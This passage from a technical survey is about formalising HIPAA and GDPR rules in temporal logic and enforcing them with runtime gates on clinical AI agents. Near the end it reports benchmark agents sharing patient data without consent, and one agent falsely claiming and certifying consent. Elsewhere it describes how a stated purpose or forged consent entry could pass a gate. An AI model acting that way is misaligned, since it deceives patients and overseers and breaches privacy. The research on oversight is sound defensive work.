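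- the purpose is the sender's own treatment, payment or health care operations.

The clinic is a covered entity, a kidney result is PHI, and seeking approval for a drug counts as payment. The positive norm therefore holds, and only one such norm needs to hold.

Every negative norm must hold as well. The one about psychotherapy notes applies only to messages that contain such notes, so a summary without them satisfies it automatically. If the agent attaches a page of a therapist's separate notes, the permission for payment still holds, because those notes are PHI too, but the negative norm fails unless the patient has signed an authorisation. The formula covers every item in the message, so one forbidden page makes the whole message unlawful. A gate could remove the page and send the rest.

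This permission places no condition on the recipient. If the agent sent the summary to the wrong insurer and gave "payment" as the purpose, all three conditions would appear to hold. In law the disclosure would not be for payment, so the norm should fail. The encoding is logically sound here, but its result depends almost entirely on the stated purpose, which the agent can supply.

The minimum necessary standard adds one more condition, and a person still has to decide whether it is met. The formula also covers only HIPAA, so if the summary included the addiction programme's letter, the clinic could violate 42 CFR Part 2 even when maysend is true.

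### Gaps in the text

Anyone translating a law into logic has to choose a reading wherever the text allows two. Under HIPAA, for example, a hospital may give information to a public health authority to control a disease. The authority might then be limited to that purpose, or it might be free to use the information for any other lawful purpose. DeYoung and colleagues found nothing in HIPAA that settles which reading is correct, either for this clause or in general.

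The stricter reading protects patients better, but it can interfere with care. In their example, a doctor sends blood samples to an outside laboratory and forgets to list billing among the permitted purposes. The laboratory can't bill the patient, so it doesn't finish the analysis. The same choice arises for the metformin agent, which reads a kidney result to set a dose and might later put it in a report on the quality of care. A gate must block the report if the purpose is attached to the result itself, but can allow it under the permission for health care operations if the purpose is attached only to the first look-up. The drafters left this point of law open, so an engineer who picks either reading is deciding it for them.

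DeYoung and colleagues found a different problem in GLBA, which restricts what an outside company may do with information it received from a bank. If that company lawfully passes the information to a second company, the restriction no longer applies, because the second company didn't receive it from a bank. They wrote a corrected formula that traces information back to its origin. The corrected version is probably closer to what Congress meant, but it is stricter than the law Congress passed.

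### Why one count gives 47 clauses and another gives 17

DeYoung and colleagues estimated that organisations could enforce 47 of the 84 HIPAA clauses with little or no audit effort per transmission. A year later, three of the same researchers found only 17 clauses in which a program could check every condition (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011, *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*). The two papers used nearly the same encoding but measured different things.

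The first count measures human work. Of the 47 clauses, 17 need no human work per message, and 30 need a little from a trained non-expert, such as confirming a message's purpose. The 37 clauses outside this group need more work from a medical or legal expert.

The second count measures how many conditions a program can settle, as part of a method for auditing logs after the event. Garg and colleagues broke the clauses into 881 separate conditions and calculated, for each clause, the share that a program could check:

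| Share of a clause's conditions that a program can check | Number of clauses |
|---|---|
| All | 17 |
| At least 80%, but not all | 24 |
| 50% to 79% | 29 |
| Some, but under 50% | 8 |
| None | 6 |

The share of a clause's conditions that a program can check is not a reliable measure of how much work is left for people. The clause on suspicious deaths has six conditions and would score 83% if a program could check all but the suspicion itself, yet DeYoung and colleagues give it as an example of a clause that needs an expert. By contrast, five of the six clauses that score zero have only one condition each, and a clerk could settle it in seconds if it is easy.

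For a hard constraint, 17 is the more relevant figure, because a gate that decides alone must be able to check every condition. Even the 17 depends on preparation. A program can settle only 303 of the 881 conditions (34%) in the encoding as written. Garg and colleagues estimate that a little design work, mainly standard message formats, would make another 402 checkable, bringing the total to 80%. DeYoung and colleagues rely on the same kind of preparation, such as having a lawyer approve one template for all messages of a certain type, or setting up a hospital information desk that sees only directory information and answers only directory requests. A clinic could do the same for drug approvals with a fixed form and an agent that does nothing else. An agent that writes free text loses most of this benefit, because a program then has to determine what each message contains, and all 84 clauses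 depend on that.

Neither count reflects how often each clause comes up. A clinic might use the payment clause a hundred times a day and the one about suspicious deaths once in ten years. Garg and colleagues note that measuring how often clauses are used would require real data.

DeYoung and colleagues concluded that checks at the moment of access could not enforce HIPAA on their own. Since waiting for a person could delay care, they recommended that a system assume the conditions it can't check are met, let the action proceed and leave those conditions to a later audit. That may be sensible for a hospital, but it means most clauses are not enforced as hard constraints.

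### Monitoring the GDPR

The best-known attempt to check the GDPR automatically is by Arfelt, Basin and Debois, in *Monitoring the GDPR* (2019). They looked for articles under which one observable event requires or forbids another, and they set aside the rest of the 99 articles for one of these reasons:

- Some articles have no bearing on whether a particular organisation complies, such as those on supervisory authorities, penalties and the powers of member states.
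- Others regulate the organisation and not its handling of individual records. Articles 24 to 29 (including data protection by design), 32 (security), 33 and 34 (breach notices) and 35 to 39 (impact assessments and data protection officers) are in this group. An organisation can break these rules, but the relevant acts are too few to need automated checks.
- Others require someone to interpret content or circumstances. They include most of the principles in Article 5, the conditions for valid consent, and Article 22 on automated decisions.

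Parts of eight articles remained: 5, 6, 7, 13, 15, 17, 18 and 21. Article 9, on health data, is in none of the lists, so the formulas do not test for the exception that a hospital needs. The hospital's lawyers would have to decide whether that exception applies before the software logged a legal ground.

Arfelt and colleagues write the rules in metric first-order temporal logic, which can express statements about people, data and the timing of events. With the names shortened, their formula for lawful processing under Article 6(1) is:

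use(patient, data) IMPLIES ONCE (consent(patient, data) OR ground(patient, data))

ONCE means "at some time up to now". So whenever the organisation uses a type of data about a patient, the log must already show either consent or another legal ground. This formula can't handle a change of mind, so the one for Article 7(3) adds withdrawal:

use(patient, data) IMPLIES (ONCE ground(patient, data)) OR (NOT revoke(patient, data) SINCE consent(patient, data))

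The last part is true if the patient consented at some point and has not withdrawn consent since. Suppose a patient agrees on Monday to let the clinic use her blood sugar results in a study, then withdraws her consent on Wednesday. If the agent uses the results for the study on Thursday, the first formula is still true because she once consented, but the second is false, so the monitor reports a violation.

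But the clinic also needs her blood sugar results for her care, and it may have logged a legal ground for that. The second formula then becomes true again, because ground(patient, data) includes a person and a type of data but no purpose. The agent could keep using her results in the study after she withdrew, and the monitor would report nothing.

The formula for the right to object under Article 21 has the opposite fault. As written, it allows a use only if the log contains a legal ground to which the person has not objected, so it would flag every use that relies on consent alone. Both faults are small errors in a careful paper, and an extra argument or clause would fix them, but they show how easily a short, plausible formula can be stricter or looser than the law.

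Arfelt and colleagues concede a more serious limit, which would remain even if every formula were perfect. They can verify that an organisation has claimed a legal ground, but not that the ground would hold up in court. If a clinic's software writes a "ground" entry before every look-up, all the look-ups pass, including those with no lawful basis.

Data minimisation has been formalised less successfully. The formula they tried requires an organisation to eventually use whatever it collects. They judged this too strict, citing an airline that properly asks for an emergency contact but almost never needs it. The formula is also too lax, because a metformin agent could satisfy it by opening a patient's telephone number and putting it in a message, even if it didn't need the number. Finally, the formula sets no deadline, so a monitor could never report a violation while the data might still be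 used later.

### Seventeen violations in a grant-maker's log

Arfelt and colleagues tested their formulas on a real log from the Dreyer Foundation, which gives grants to lawyers and architects. The log held 12,151 events from 587 applications between December 2013 and June 2015. None of the entries mentioned consent or legal grounds, so the researchers first had to match entries to these concepts. They treated "Application received" as consent, because applicants had to tick a box before submitting the form. They treated "Approve" as a legal ground for using the applicant's bank account number, because the foundation had no reason to hold the number before awarding a grant.

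The monitor found 17 violations. Eight concerned lawful processing: seven applicants had supplied an account number before approval, and the foundation made one payment with no approval on record. Another eight applicants withdrew soon after applying, and the foundation never deleted their data. In the last case, someone logged a final payment after the application had been marked complete, so the foundation appeared to use data it had already deleted.

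The log predates the GDPR, so none of these events broke the regulation at the time. Arfelt and colleagues say that by the letter of the GDPR there were no false alarms. That seems right if one accepts their translation of the log, but the result depends heavily on that translation. They turned every notice of rejection into a deletion event because they understood that the foundation deletes rejected applications. If the foundation had kept them all, the monitor would not have detected it. A hospital log would need the same kind of translation, with many more types of event and more room for generous assumptions.

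### From monitoring to enforcement

The collection of more than 900 formulas, called DAPRECO, covers most of the GDPR apart from Articles 51 to 76, according to its creators. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić, 2024) converts part of it into a form that a program could enforce. The paper reports a number of inaccuracies in DAPRECO and attributes them partly to its choice of logic and working method. It sets four requirements for a usable specification: a program must be able to enforce it, the system must report and control the relevant actions, the specification must follow an acceptable reading of the law, and both lawyers and engineers must be able to understand it. Software can test only the first of these. The paper's case study did not involve legal experts, so it can't show that the corrected formulas follow an acceptable reading of the law.

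Working software already enforces some GDPR rules. *Enforcing the GDPR* (2023) presented the first enforceable specification of a core set of provisions, centred on individuals' rights, and applied it to three web applications. *Mechanizing Privacy by Design* (Basin, Hublet and colleagues, 2025) reports that this line of work now enforces six key requirements in web applications, adding at most 10 milliseconds of delay. Speed is therefore unlikely to be the obstacle for a clinical agent, whose language model takes far longer to answer.

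Their consent formula includes a purpose, which the 2019 version lacked, but it leaves out every legal basis except consent. The formula is only a teaching example, but a hospital that applied it as written would block most ordinary care, which seldom relies on consent under the GDPR.

Basin and colleagues also point out that a correct formula is not enough. If a rule requires consent before each use of data, an enforcement program could satisfy it by adding a false consent entry to the log every time. The specification must therefore also state which events the program may create or block, so that it can block a use of data but never create a consent.

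### Languages that lawyers can read

Few lawyers can check a page of temporal logic, so several groups have designed languages closer to legal text. *eFLINT* presents one whose rules a computer can run, and tests it on the GDPR's provisions for consent (Article 6(1)(a)) and the right to correct inaccurate data (Article 16). Arfelt and colleagues had classed Article 16 as needing interpretation, so whether a provision counts as formalisable depends partly on how much the person encoding it is willing to leave for people to decide.

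Lex, developed at ETH Zurich, is a readable language that compiles into the same temporal logic that Basin and colleagues enforce. Laws describe general events, such as "sending an email for marketing", while software reports particular ones, such as a call to a certain function. *Refinement of Legal Specifications in the Lex Programming Language* (Degelo, 2025) extends Lex so that someone can write the general rules once and then link them to each system's events with a short specification. In principle, one team could encode HIPAA and every hospital could connect it to its own record system. Each hospital would still have to get the links right. If it left out the appointment reminder tool, for example, the general rule would never apply to information its agent sent through that tool.

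Degelo's case study covers the EU's ePrivacy Directive and an open-source ticketing platform. No one has yet fully encoded the GDPR's rules on health data in any of these languages.

### Can language models do the translation?

Encoding a law by hand is slow and requires rare expertise. A language model can do it faster, and the code it writes will usually run. But *Law And Order* (2026), a paper on tax law, warns that a well-formed program may encode a different rule from the one in the statute.

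*GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline built to catch such errors. One AI agent reads a GDPR article and writes a short fictional case, a rule and a list of facts. Four others score the scenario, the format, the logic and the legal accuracy, each out of 100. Drafts go back for revision until their average score passes 70, and then people review them. The models did well where a clear trigger leads to a clear result. They did poorly on absolute rights, narrow exceptions, violations by inaction, and the difference between a right and the procedure for exercising it. Most failures came from how the model framed the rule, not from faulty logic, so a program that checks only for consistency would miss them.

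The pipeline also treats any fact missing from the list as not established. This is safe for conditions, since a missing consent counts as no consent. It is risky for exceptions because, if a patient objected but nobody recorded it, the exception does not apply and the rule permits the use. Nguyen and colleagues caution that a "true" result does not necessarily mean that an organisation complies with the law.

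*By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (Vernie and Grabmair, 2026) measured how much models disagree when they encode the same law. Vernie and Grabmair had nine leading models encode ten EU provisions, including Articles 6, 9, 17 and 22 of the GDPR, as trees of yes-or-no conditions. Another model matched the conditions that meant the same thing, and a logic solver then listed every combination of facts on which two encodings gave different answers.

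For example, suppose two models encode the health care exception in Article 9, but only one includes the professional secrecy requirement in Article 9(3). Their trees look almost identical and disagree only when the purpose is care but nobody involved has a duty of secrecy, as might happen if a software vendor's staff read charts to fix an agent. The solver finds this combination, and a language model turns it into a short story for a lawyer to judge.

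Encodings that shared most of their structure still disagreed on many cases, so a reviewer can't rely on comparing two versions side by side. Some disagreements reflected legal controversies. For example, the models split about evenly on whether the EU's AI Act bans police from using a system that uses biometric data to sort people by race, and legal commentators are divided too. Better models should make fewer plain mistakes, but they can't resolve disagreements among lawyers.

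The study measures disagreement, not error, because it has no correct encoding to compare against. A language model did the matching, and Vernie and Grabmair leave open how accurate it was, so some of the disagreements may be matching errors. A clinic could still use the method by generating several encodings of a rule and having its lawyers decide the disputed cases before using the agent with patients. Encodings that all agree could still be wrong, because the models may have made the same mistake.

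## Which duties can be enforced by blocking an action?

Even when a formula states a duty accurately, a gate that only blocks actions may be unable to enforce it. The gate can stop the metformin agent from sending a therapist's notes to the insurer, but it can't make the clinic answer a patient who has asked for a copy of her record. The clinic breaks that duty by doing nothing, so there is no action to block. Computer scientists have worked out fairly precisely which rules a gate can enforce by blocking, and what other powers it needs to enforce the rest.

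### Safety and liveness

A safety property requires that something bad never happens. The term has nothing to do with patient safety. What matters is that every violation has a definite moment, after which nothing can repair it. Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), give the usual definition. A set P of acceptable traces is a safety property if, for every trace σ that is not in P,

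there is a number i such that σ_{<i} τ is not in P for any continuation τ

where σ_{<i} is the first i steps of σ. "Never send psychotherapy notes without an authorisation" is a safety property, because once the notes have gone, no later authorisation makes the trace lawful.

A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. No finite log can show a violation, because the good thing could still happen later. Arfelt and colleagues write the GDPR's limit on storage as a rule of this kind, which requires an organisation to eventually delete whatever data it collects. A clinic that has kept a record for forty years has not broken this rule, because it could still delete the record.

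Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. If a clinic must answer within 30 days and hasn't done so by the end of the thirtieth day, the violation is final. A gate still usually can't enforce such a rule.

### A monitor that can only stop a program

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) considers a monitor that watches a program's steps and can only terminate the program when the next step would break a rule. The paper proves that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that meet three conditions. First, each run must satisfy or break the rule by itself, because the monitor sees only one run. Second, a run that is unacceptable now must be stopped even if a later step would have put things right, because the monitor can't see the future. Third, a bad run must be rejected after a finite number of steps.

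In one of Schneider's examples, a customer has paid a seller for a service. A monitor can block everything the seller does except providing that service, but the seller can still do nothing. Similarly, a monitor can block a clinic's other actions until it answers a request for records, but the clinic can still leave the request unanswered.

When several monitors of this kind run together, they enforce all their rules at once, so one team could write a gate for HIPAA and another could write one for the addiction-record rules in 42 CFR Part 2. A gate that enforces a strict rule also enforces any looser rule that the strict one implies. A gate that blocks everything enforces every safety property, so a clinic can't judge a gate only by counting violations.

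But a monitor that can only stop the program cannot enforce every safety property. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. Time keeps passing after the program stops, so the wait still exceeds the limit. If the rule counted program steps instead, stopping the program would be enough.

### Suppressing, causing and observing

Basin, Jugé and colleagues built this difference into the theory by separating the actions an enforcer can control from those it can only observe. They compare two rules. The first forbids logging in for three units of time after a failure, and an enforcer can apply it by blocking the login. The second requires a delivery within three units of time after a request. This rule is broken when the clock ticks past the deadline, which the enforcer can observe but not prevent. In their refined theory, blocking works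 only if every violation comes from an action the enforcer controls.

In other models, an enforcer can cause actions as well as block them. *Real-time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (Hublet, Basin and Krstić, 2022) uses a set of doors as an example. The enforcer can stop a door from opening (*suppress* the action) and close an open door (*cause* the action), but it can only observe knocks. It therefore cannot enforce the safety property that nobody ever knocks.

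The clinic's events divide in a similar way:

| Event | What an enforcer can do |
|---|---|
| The agent opens a kidney result or sends a summary | Suppress it |
| The record system deletes an item or gives a patient a copy | Cause it |
| A patient consents, withdraws consent or asks for a copy | Only observe it |
| A day passes | Only observe it |
| A doctor thinks carefully about a recommended dose | Nothing, because no software can observe it |

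These entries partly depend on how the clinic builds its software. Hublet and colleagues' work on an enforceable GDPR specification points out that an enforcer can cause a deletion only if the system gives it a function for deleting specific items. Many record systems may have no such function.

Recent tools for AI agents use the same theory. *VIGIL* (2026) checks an agent's proposed actions against the record of its whole run, with rules such as "this action is permitted only after that check". The system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) steers the model towards a permitted tool call when it starts to write a forbidden one. Steering the model is more useful than stopping the agent, but Schneider had already found that letting a program try a different step doesn't make more rules enforceable.

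### Giving the gate a memory

Rules about consent depend on the past, so the gate needs a memory. The first section put the whole trace into the state s_t. Keeping the memory separate, as q_t, shows how little of the trace a rule really needs. After each event e_t, the gate updates its memory by a fixed function δ, and then decides which actions are admissible:

q_{t+1} = δ(q_t, e_t)

A(s_t, q_t) = { a : c_k(s_t, q_t, a) = 0 for every rule k }

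This turns a rule about history into a check on one action. Schneider's monitors work the same way. He noted that some safety properties need a memory that grows without limit, but he expected the rules people use in practice to need only a modest amount.

For consent, one bit is enough for each combination of patient, type of data and purpose. Consent sets the bit to 1, withdrawal sets it to 0, and other events leave it alone. Take the patient from the previous section who let the clinic use her blood sugar results in a study and then changed her mind. Suppose she later changes it back, and that consent is the study's only legal basis:

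| Day | Event | Consent bit | May the agent use her results in the study? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | She consents | 1 | Yes |
| Wednesday | She withdraws consent | 0 | No |
| Thursday | The agent tries to use a result, and the gate blocks it | 0 | No |
| Next Monday | She consents again | 1 | Yes |
| Next Tuesday | The clinic erases last year's result at her request | 1 | Yes, except the erased result |

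The gate has to apply the patient's latest consent or withdrawal. If it checked for any past withdrawal, it would block the study even after the patient consented again. Erasure, unlike withdrawal, can't be reversed. Arfelt and colleagues' rule forbids any use of an item after its deletion, so the gate marks that item permanently. A new blood test gets a new identifier, so it starts unmarked.

Withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier use of the data unlawful. However, an agent that read a result before the withdrawal may still have it in its working text afterward, and a gate that checks only look-ups would miss a new use. The gate also has to check what the agent sends.

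### Why deadlines resist blocking

The gate can't enforce a deadline just by blocking actions, even if it stores the due date of every open request. On the last day, the agent may be doing only lawful work on other patients. Blocking that work wouldn't answer the request, so the enforcer has to start the response itself.

A duty to act can be partly enforced as a ban on finishing the task before the act is done. *CaMeLoT* (2026) considers an agent that handles security incidents and must resolve or escalate each incident's ticket before it finishes. A gate could block the "finish" step until the agent has done one or the other. A clinic could likewise stop an agent from closing a request for records before it has sent them. This would catch an agent that forgets to send the records, but not one that leaves the request open while the deadline passes.

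Even stating the deadline correctly is difficult. Arfelt and colleagues write the right of access as:

access_request(patient) IMPLIES EVENTUALLY[0,30d] grant_access(patient)

The GDPR gives the clinic one month to answer a request, which is not always 30 days. A request that arrives on 1 July is due on 1 August, so the 30-day formula flags a violation a day too soon. A request that arrives on 31 January is due on the last day of February, so the formula allows a day or two too many. The regulation also requires an answer "without undue delay". A clinic that could answer in five minutes but always waits until day 29 may therefore break the law even though it satisfies the formula.

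The possible extension to three months matters more. To use it, the clinic must tell the patient within the first month and give its reasons. The formula would report every such extension as a violation. One could replace it with two rules:

- Within one month of the request, the clinic either grants access or sends a notice of extension.
- If it sends a notice, it grants access within three months of the request.

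An enforcer that can send the notice could then satisfy the first rule by extending the deadline for every request, even when no extension was necessary. So the clinic should let the enforcer observe extensions but never cause them, and a staff member has to decide whether the reason for each one is good enough. The same applies to HIPAA's extension. A complete version would also need an exception for requests that the clinic may lawfully refuse.

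### Enforcement in three web applications

*Enforcing the GDPR* describes a working system that can suppress any use of personal data and can cause four actions: giving a person access, correcting data, erasing data, and telling other organisations about an erasure. With these powers it covers use based on consent or another legal ground, and the rights of access, correction, erasure, restriction and objection.

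The system has three parts. An extension in the user's browser records which purposes the user accepts for each piece of data and attaches a tag to every input. The application runs in an environment that passes the tag on to anything it computes from that input. A separate privacy platform keeps the trace, checks it against the formula and gives people a dashboard for exercising their rights. When the application is about to show or send something, the environment reports the purpose and all the tags to the platform, which replies with the actions to suppress or cause.

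The tags address the problem of results the agent has already read. If a program computes a dose from a kidney result, the dose carries the kidney result's tag, and a later withdrawal of consent can block both. This works because the environment controls the programming language and can follow each calculation. It is hard to follow a fact through a language model in the same way. The cautious choice is to tag everything the model writes with the tags of everything it has read, but a gate would then block far too much.

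The researchers moved three existing applications to the system: a small social network, a conference manager, and a health record manager called HIPAA. Privacy-specific code made up less than 10% of each one. In tests on a laptop, ordinary requests such as showing one patient took less than 75 milliseconds in total. The 10-millisecond figure in the previous section covers only the extra computation inside the application's environment. Waiting for the platform's decision took 70% to 90% of the running time, but the delay is still small for a clinic.

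The formulas correct two mistakes in the earlier work by Arfelt and colleagues, which let any user's consent justify the use of somebody else's data and let an organisation override an objection by claiming the same legal ground again. But the flaw with purposes remains, because the formulas still don't link a legal ground to a purpose.

The new rule on objections is also too broad for a hospital, because an objection specifies an item of data but not a purpose. Suppose a patient objects to the use of her kidney result in planning statistics. If the hospital has previously claimed a legal ground for that result, the formula forbids every later use of it, including its use to set her dose. This is a serious error in a clinic, but adding the purpose to both events would fix most of it.

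The articles that the system at least partly supports appear in 66% of the violations on a public list of GDPR fines. The researchers treat this figure as a rough maximum. Security, which the system doesn't cover, appears in 22% of cases, data minimisation in 10% and storage limits in 9%.

### Acting just before the deadline

The 2023 system acts only in response to an event. It can erase data as soon as a request arrives, but it can't wait until day 30 and act then if nothing else happens that day. *In the Nick of Time* (2016) had already studied how to act in advance to prevent obligations from being broken. *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement* (Hublet, Lima and colleagues, 2024) extended this approach to rules about particular people and records.

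Provisions are duties that depend on the past and present, while obligations depend on the future. To enforce a provision, the enforcer only has to react to the current action. To enforce an obligation, it keeps a list of outstanding duties and checks the list before each tick of the clock. For example, suppose a user asks for deletion on day 10 and the limit is 30 days. The enforcer does nothing on days 10 to 39, then orders the deletion on day 40, just before the date changes.

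They tested the tool on the grant-maker's log that Arfelt and colleagues had used. It kept up when they replayed the log's 515 days in less than two minutes, 400,000 times faster than real time, and its slowest response took 96 milliseconds. Because this was a replay, nobody had to build the functions that delete or send anything. Building those functions may be the harder part in a hospital.

The tool could enforce every formula from the earlier study except the one for data minimisation, which requires the organisation to use whatever it collects. An enforcer would have to block all collection or force the organisation to use the data, and forcing a use would defeat the rule's purpose. To enforce the limit on storage, the tool had to replace "eventually" with a fixed number of days, so the enforcer will sometimes delete data that the original rule allowed the organisation to keep.

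If the enforcer waits until the last day to act, staff get the whole period to handle a request properly, and it steps in only if they don't. But it then responds automatically to requests that nobody has looked at, and might send a patient's record to an impostor or delete a record the clinic must keep. Having the enforcer alert a named person on day 20 and again on day 25 seems safer for a clinic. The alerts don't guarantee that the clinic meets the deadline, but a mistaken alert does no lasting harm.

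The duty to report breaches is even harder to enforce. An enforcer could send the authority a form within 72 hours, but only after somebody had noticed the breach, and it couldn't investigate what had happened.

In their 2025 account of this research, Basin and colleagues describe a newer enforcer, a library that connects it to ordinary Python programs, and a simpler tool that only suppresses actions. Developers give the simpler tool a list of the personal data and the permitted purposes, and it generates the code that checks them. Sixty students on a security course built the same small event-management site once by hand and once with the tool. With the tool they needed 33% less time, wrote an eighth of the code, and produced applications that were on average 64% less prone to privacy violations. Results from students building a small site may not carry over to hospital software, but they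 are some evidence that ordinary developers make fewer mistakes when they don't write the checks themselves.

A clinical gate should return an explicit refusal when a program tries to read data without permission. The generated code returns a default value instead, and an agent that received one in place of a kidney result might take it for a real measurement and set the dose from it.

### Dead ends

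An agent can obey every rule and still end up with no acceptable action left. Suppose the metformin agent changes a dose by cancelling the old prescription and then writing a new one. The clinic's two hard constraints forbid the agent from prescribing metformin without a current kidney result and from using a result whose use the patient has restricted. Just after the agent cancels the old prescription, the patient disputes the accuracy of her kidney result and restricts its use. The agent now can't write the new prescription or restore the old one, because either would mean prescribing metformin without a kidney result it may use, so the patient is left without a prescription.

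In the 2022 paper by Hublet and colleagues, a rule is enforceable only if the enforcer can always restore compliance by suppressing or causing actions, whatever the system tries next. In the metformin case, it can do this by blocking both prescriptions. The definition guarantees that the enforcer can comply with the rule, but not that the patient's care can continue.

To avoid dead ends, the gate would have to look ahead. Writing x for the pair (s_t, q_t), it would need a smaller admissible set:

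A*(x) = { a in A(x) : every state that could follow still has an acceptable action in A* }

The definition refers to itself, so a program computes it by starting with A and repeatedly removing actions that could lead to a dead end, until none remain. Waiting while the patient goes without treatment must not count as an "acceptable" action. The gate also needs a model of everything that patients, staff and other software might do next. The advantage of hard constraints described in the first section, that a gate needs no forecast, therefore applies to spotting a violation but not to avoiding a dead end.

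*CaMeLoT* helps somewhat by checking an agent's whole plan before the first step, so the agent can look for another plan if the first one breaks a rule. But this check wouldn't catch a violation that arises only because the patient restricts her data halfway through. Simple design choices may help more. The clinic could treat cancelling and rewriting a prescription as one action that either happens completely or not at all. It could also allow the agent to hand the case to a clinician at any point, in addition to any emergency override.

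### Duties that conflict

Rules that only forbid things can leave an agent with very little to do, but a gate can always satisfy all of them by blocking everything. This stops being true once some rules require action. Suppose a patient in Germany asks her doctor to erase last year's kidney results, and the clinic has encoded two rules:

- Erase data within 30 days of a request.
- Don't erase treatment records for ten years.

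No trace satisfies both rules, because on day 30 one requires the enforcer to cause the deletion and the other to suppress it.

The right to erasure has an exception for data that the law requires the clinic to keep, so the conflict comes from an encoding that left the exception out, not from the law. Arfelt and colleagues deliberately omitted the exceptions to erasure and left people to decide whether a request is valid. *Enforcing the GDPR* automates more of the response, because a user's request on the dashboard leads straight to the deletion. That may suit a social network, but it would let a patient delete records that her doctor has to keep.

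Writing the exception into the first rule would fix this, because the rule would then apply only to requests to delete data that the clinic has no duty to keep. The gate would then need a reliable label on each record showing when its retention period ends. Somebody must also decide what happens to the request when that period ends, perhaps nine years after the patient made it. Until then, the clinic could keep the record and have the gate block any use that isn't needed for retention or care.

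The 2022 theory assumes that no action is both causable and suppressable, and the 2024 paper by Hublet and colleagues leaves better handling of such actions to future work. Deletion in a hospital needs to be both, because the enforcer should carry out valid erasures and stop an agent from deleting records too early. An engineer can work around this assumption by giving the two kinds of deletion different names.

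Other conflicts remain even when the law is encoded correctly. A patient's chart may contain what her sister told the doctor about the sister's kidney disease. The patient has a right to see her data, and her sister has a right to privacy. *Enforcing the GDPR* settles such cases with a fixed priority, under which a person sees only what the other people concerned have consented to share. This is predictable and cautious, but the patient may lose access to information that matters for her treatment. A member of staff could instead weigh the two interests in each case.

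### Permitted disclosures that identify a patient together

Checking each action separately can also miss harm that builds up over several actions. Suppose the clinic has 5,000 patients and the agent sends researchers three messages about "participant 17". The first gives an age between 70 and 79, which fits 700 patients. The second gives stage 4 kidney disease, which fits 90, and the third names a village where 60 patients live. If only 35 patients are in their seventies with stage 4 disease, and only one of those lives in the village, the three messages together identify the participant, even though each fact alone fits at least 60 patients.

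The gate can use memory here too, by storing in q_t every fact it has let the researchers receive about participant 17 and blocking a message if fewer than, say, ten patients would fit all the facts together. It would then permit the first two messages and block the third. This is an ordinary safety property, and the clinic can compute the counts from its own records. However, the gate has no record of what the researchers have learned elsewhere. If the village newspaper has written about a resident in her seventies who is waiting for a kidney transplant, two messages may be enough to identify her. Two recipients could also combine what they have received, and a gate that kept a separate memory for each of them would not catch this.

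Schneider identified a deeper obstacle. Whether one run of a program leaks information depends partly on what the program would have done in other runs, which a monitor can't observe. Suppose an insurer asks every month whether each patient has a new diagnosis. The agent replies "nothing new" for most patients, and the gate blocks any reply that mentions a psychiatric diagnosis. The insurer soon learns that a missing reply means a psychiatric diagnosis. No single patient's trace contains anything wrong, so the leak can be detected only by comparing patients.

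According to Schneider, monitors meant to prevent leaks enforce a stricter rule, which each run satisfies or breaks on its own. For example, the clinic could forbid the agent to answer that question for anyone, which would stop the leak but also block many harmless replies.

Data minimisation raises a similar problem. Basin and colleagues list it among the open challenges because nobody can enforce it by watching individual runs. If the metformin agent opens a patient's telephone number and then sets the right dose, the trace doesn't show whether the agent could have set the same dose without the number.

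## How well do gates work on AI agents?

The simplest alternative to a gate is to tell the model to obey the law, but this worked poorly in a 2025 study. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 language models on 81 requests that would each breach HIPAA or the GDPR if the model complied. On average, the models complied with 86% of the requests. Adding an instruction that named both laws and told the models to follow all privacy rules lowered the average to 67%.

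These rates are weak evidence of how models handle ordinary requests, because the researchers wrote every request as a trap, modelled on slips that trained clinicians make. The models are also more than a year old, and they only answered in text. Still, at least five of the 15 models complied with over 90% of the requests after reading the instruction. The researchers then disguised the requests for the more careful models. Claude Sonnet 4 did best but still failed in 73% of the scenarios once they had tried every disguise.

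Newer models still break privacy rules when they act as agents. In *BABA-Bench*, Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney (2026) built 47 simulated cases from real ones in which an advocate helps a patient obtain care or equipment, such as a walker. The agent has to deal with insurers, clinics and suppliers, and needs the patient's permission for many steps. Fourteen models made 1,974 attempts and got the patient everything required in 921, but they broke a procedural rule in 254 of those 921 (28%). Across all attempts, the most common permission failure was exchanging patient information without consent, which happened 584 times.

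The agents could open a guide that explained when they needed consent. Among attempts by the same model, permission failures occurred in 29% of attempts where the agent opened the guide and 39% where it didn't. This comparison is observational, so the guide's actual effect may be smaller or larger than the difference suggests.

In one case, Claude Opus 5 asked a patient who needed a mobility scooter for permission to contact his primary care office, and he agreed. It then booked an appointment at a separate wheelchair clinic, gave the clinic his date of birth and insurance number, and falsely said that he had signed a consent covering the appointment. A gate that recorded consent separately for each recipient would have blocked the booking. But the agent had also ticked a box on the consent form certifying that the patient had reviewed when his permission would end, although it had never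 raised the subject with him. A gate that relied on that form would have accepted the false entry.

### Four GDPR principles as four checks

Kahani and colleagues built a gate called C-Trace. It turns everything that happens in a session into events of six types: a user's message, an agent's message, a tool call, a tool's reply, a consent and an erasure. It labels each event e with the categories of data the event carries, C(e), and the purposes it serves, Π(e). It finds the categories by searching the text for patterns, such as the format of an email address. It takes the purposes mainly from a list that assigns each tool a purpose, and adds any other purpose that the request mentions.

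C-Trace then tests the event against four predicates:

- **Consent.** If the event carries personal data for a purpose, an earlier event must record consent to that purpose, unless the policy marks the purpose as a legitimate interest.
- **Purpose limitation.** Every purpose in Π(e) must be on the policy's list of declared purposes.
- **Data minimisation.** Every category in a tool call must be on the policy's list of necessary data for at least one of the call's purposes. In symbols, C(e) ⊆ ⋃ necessary(π), where the union runs over the purposes π in Π(e).
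- **Erasure.** After an erasure event for a person, no later event may disclose that person's identifier.

The gate forwards an event that passes all four checks. If an event fails and the policy contains a suitable rewriting rule, the gate removes the offending data and checks the event again. If there is no such rule, it blocks the event.

The gate keeps two traces. One contains only the events it allowed, and later checks use it. The other contains every event, including the blocked ones, with the gate's verdict on each, so that someone can review them afterwards.

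### What C-Trace stopped

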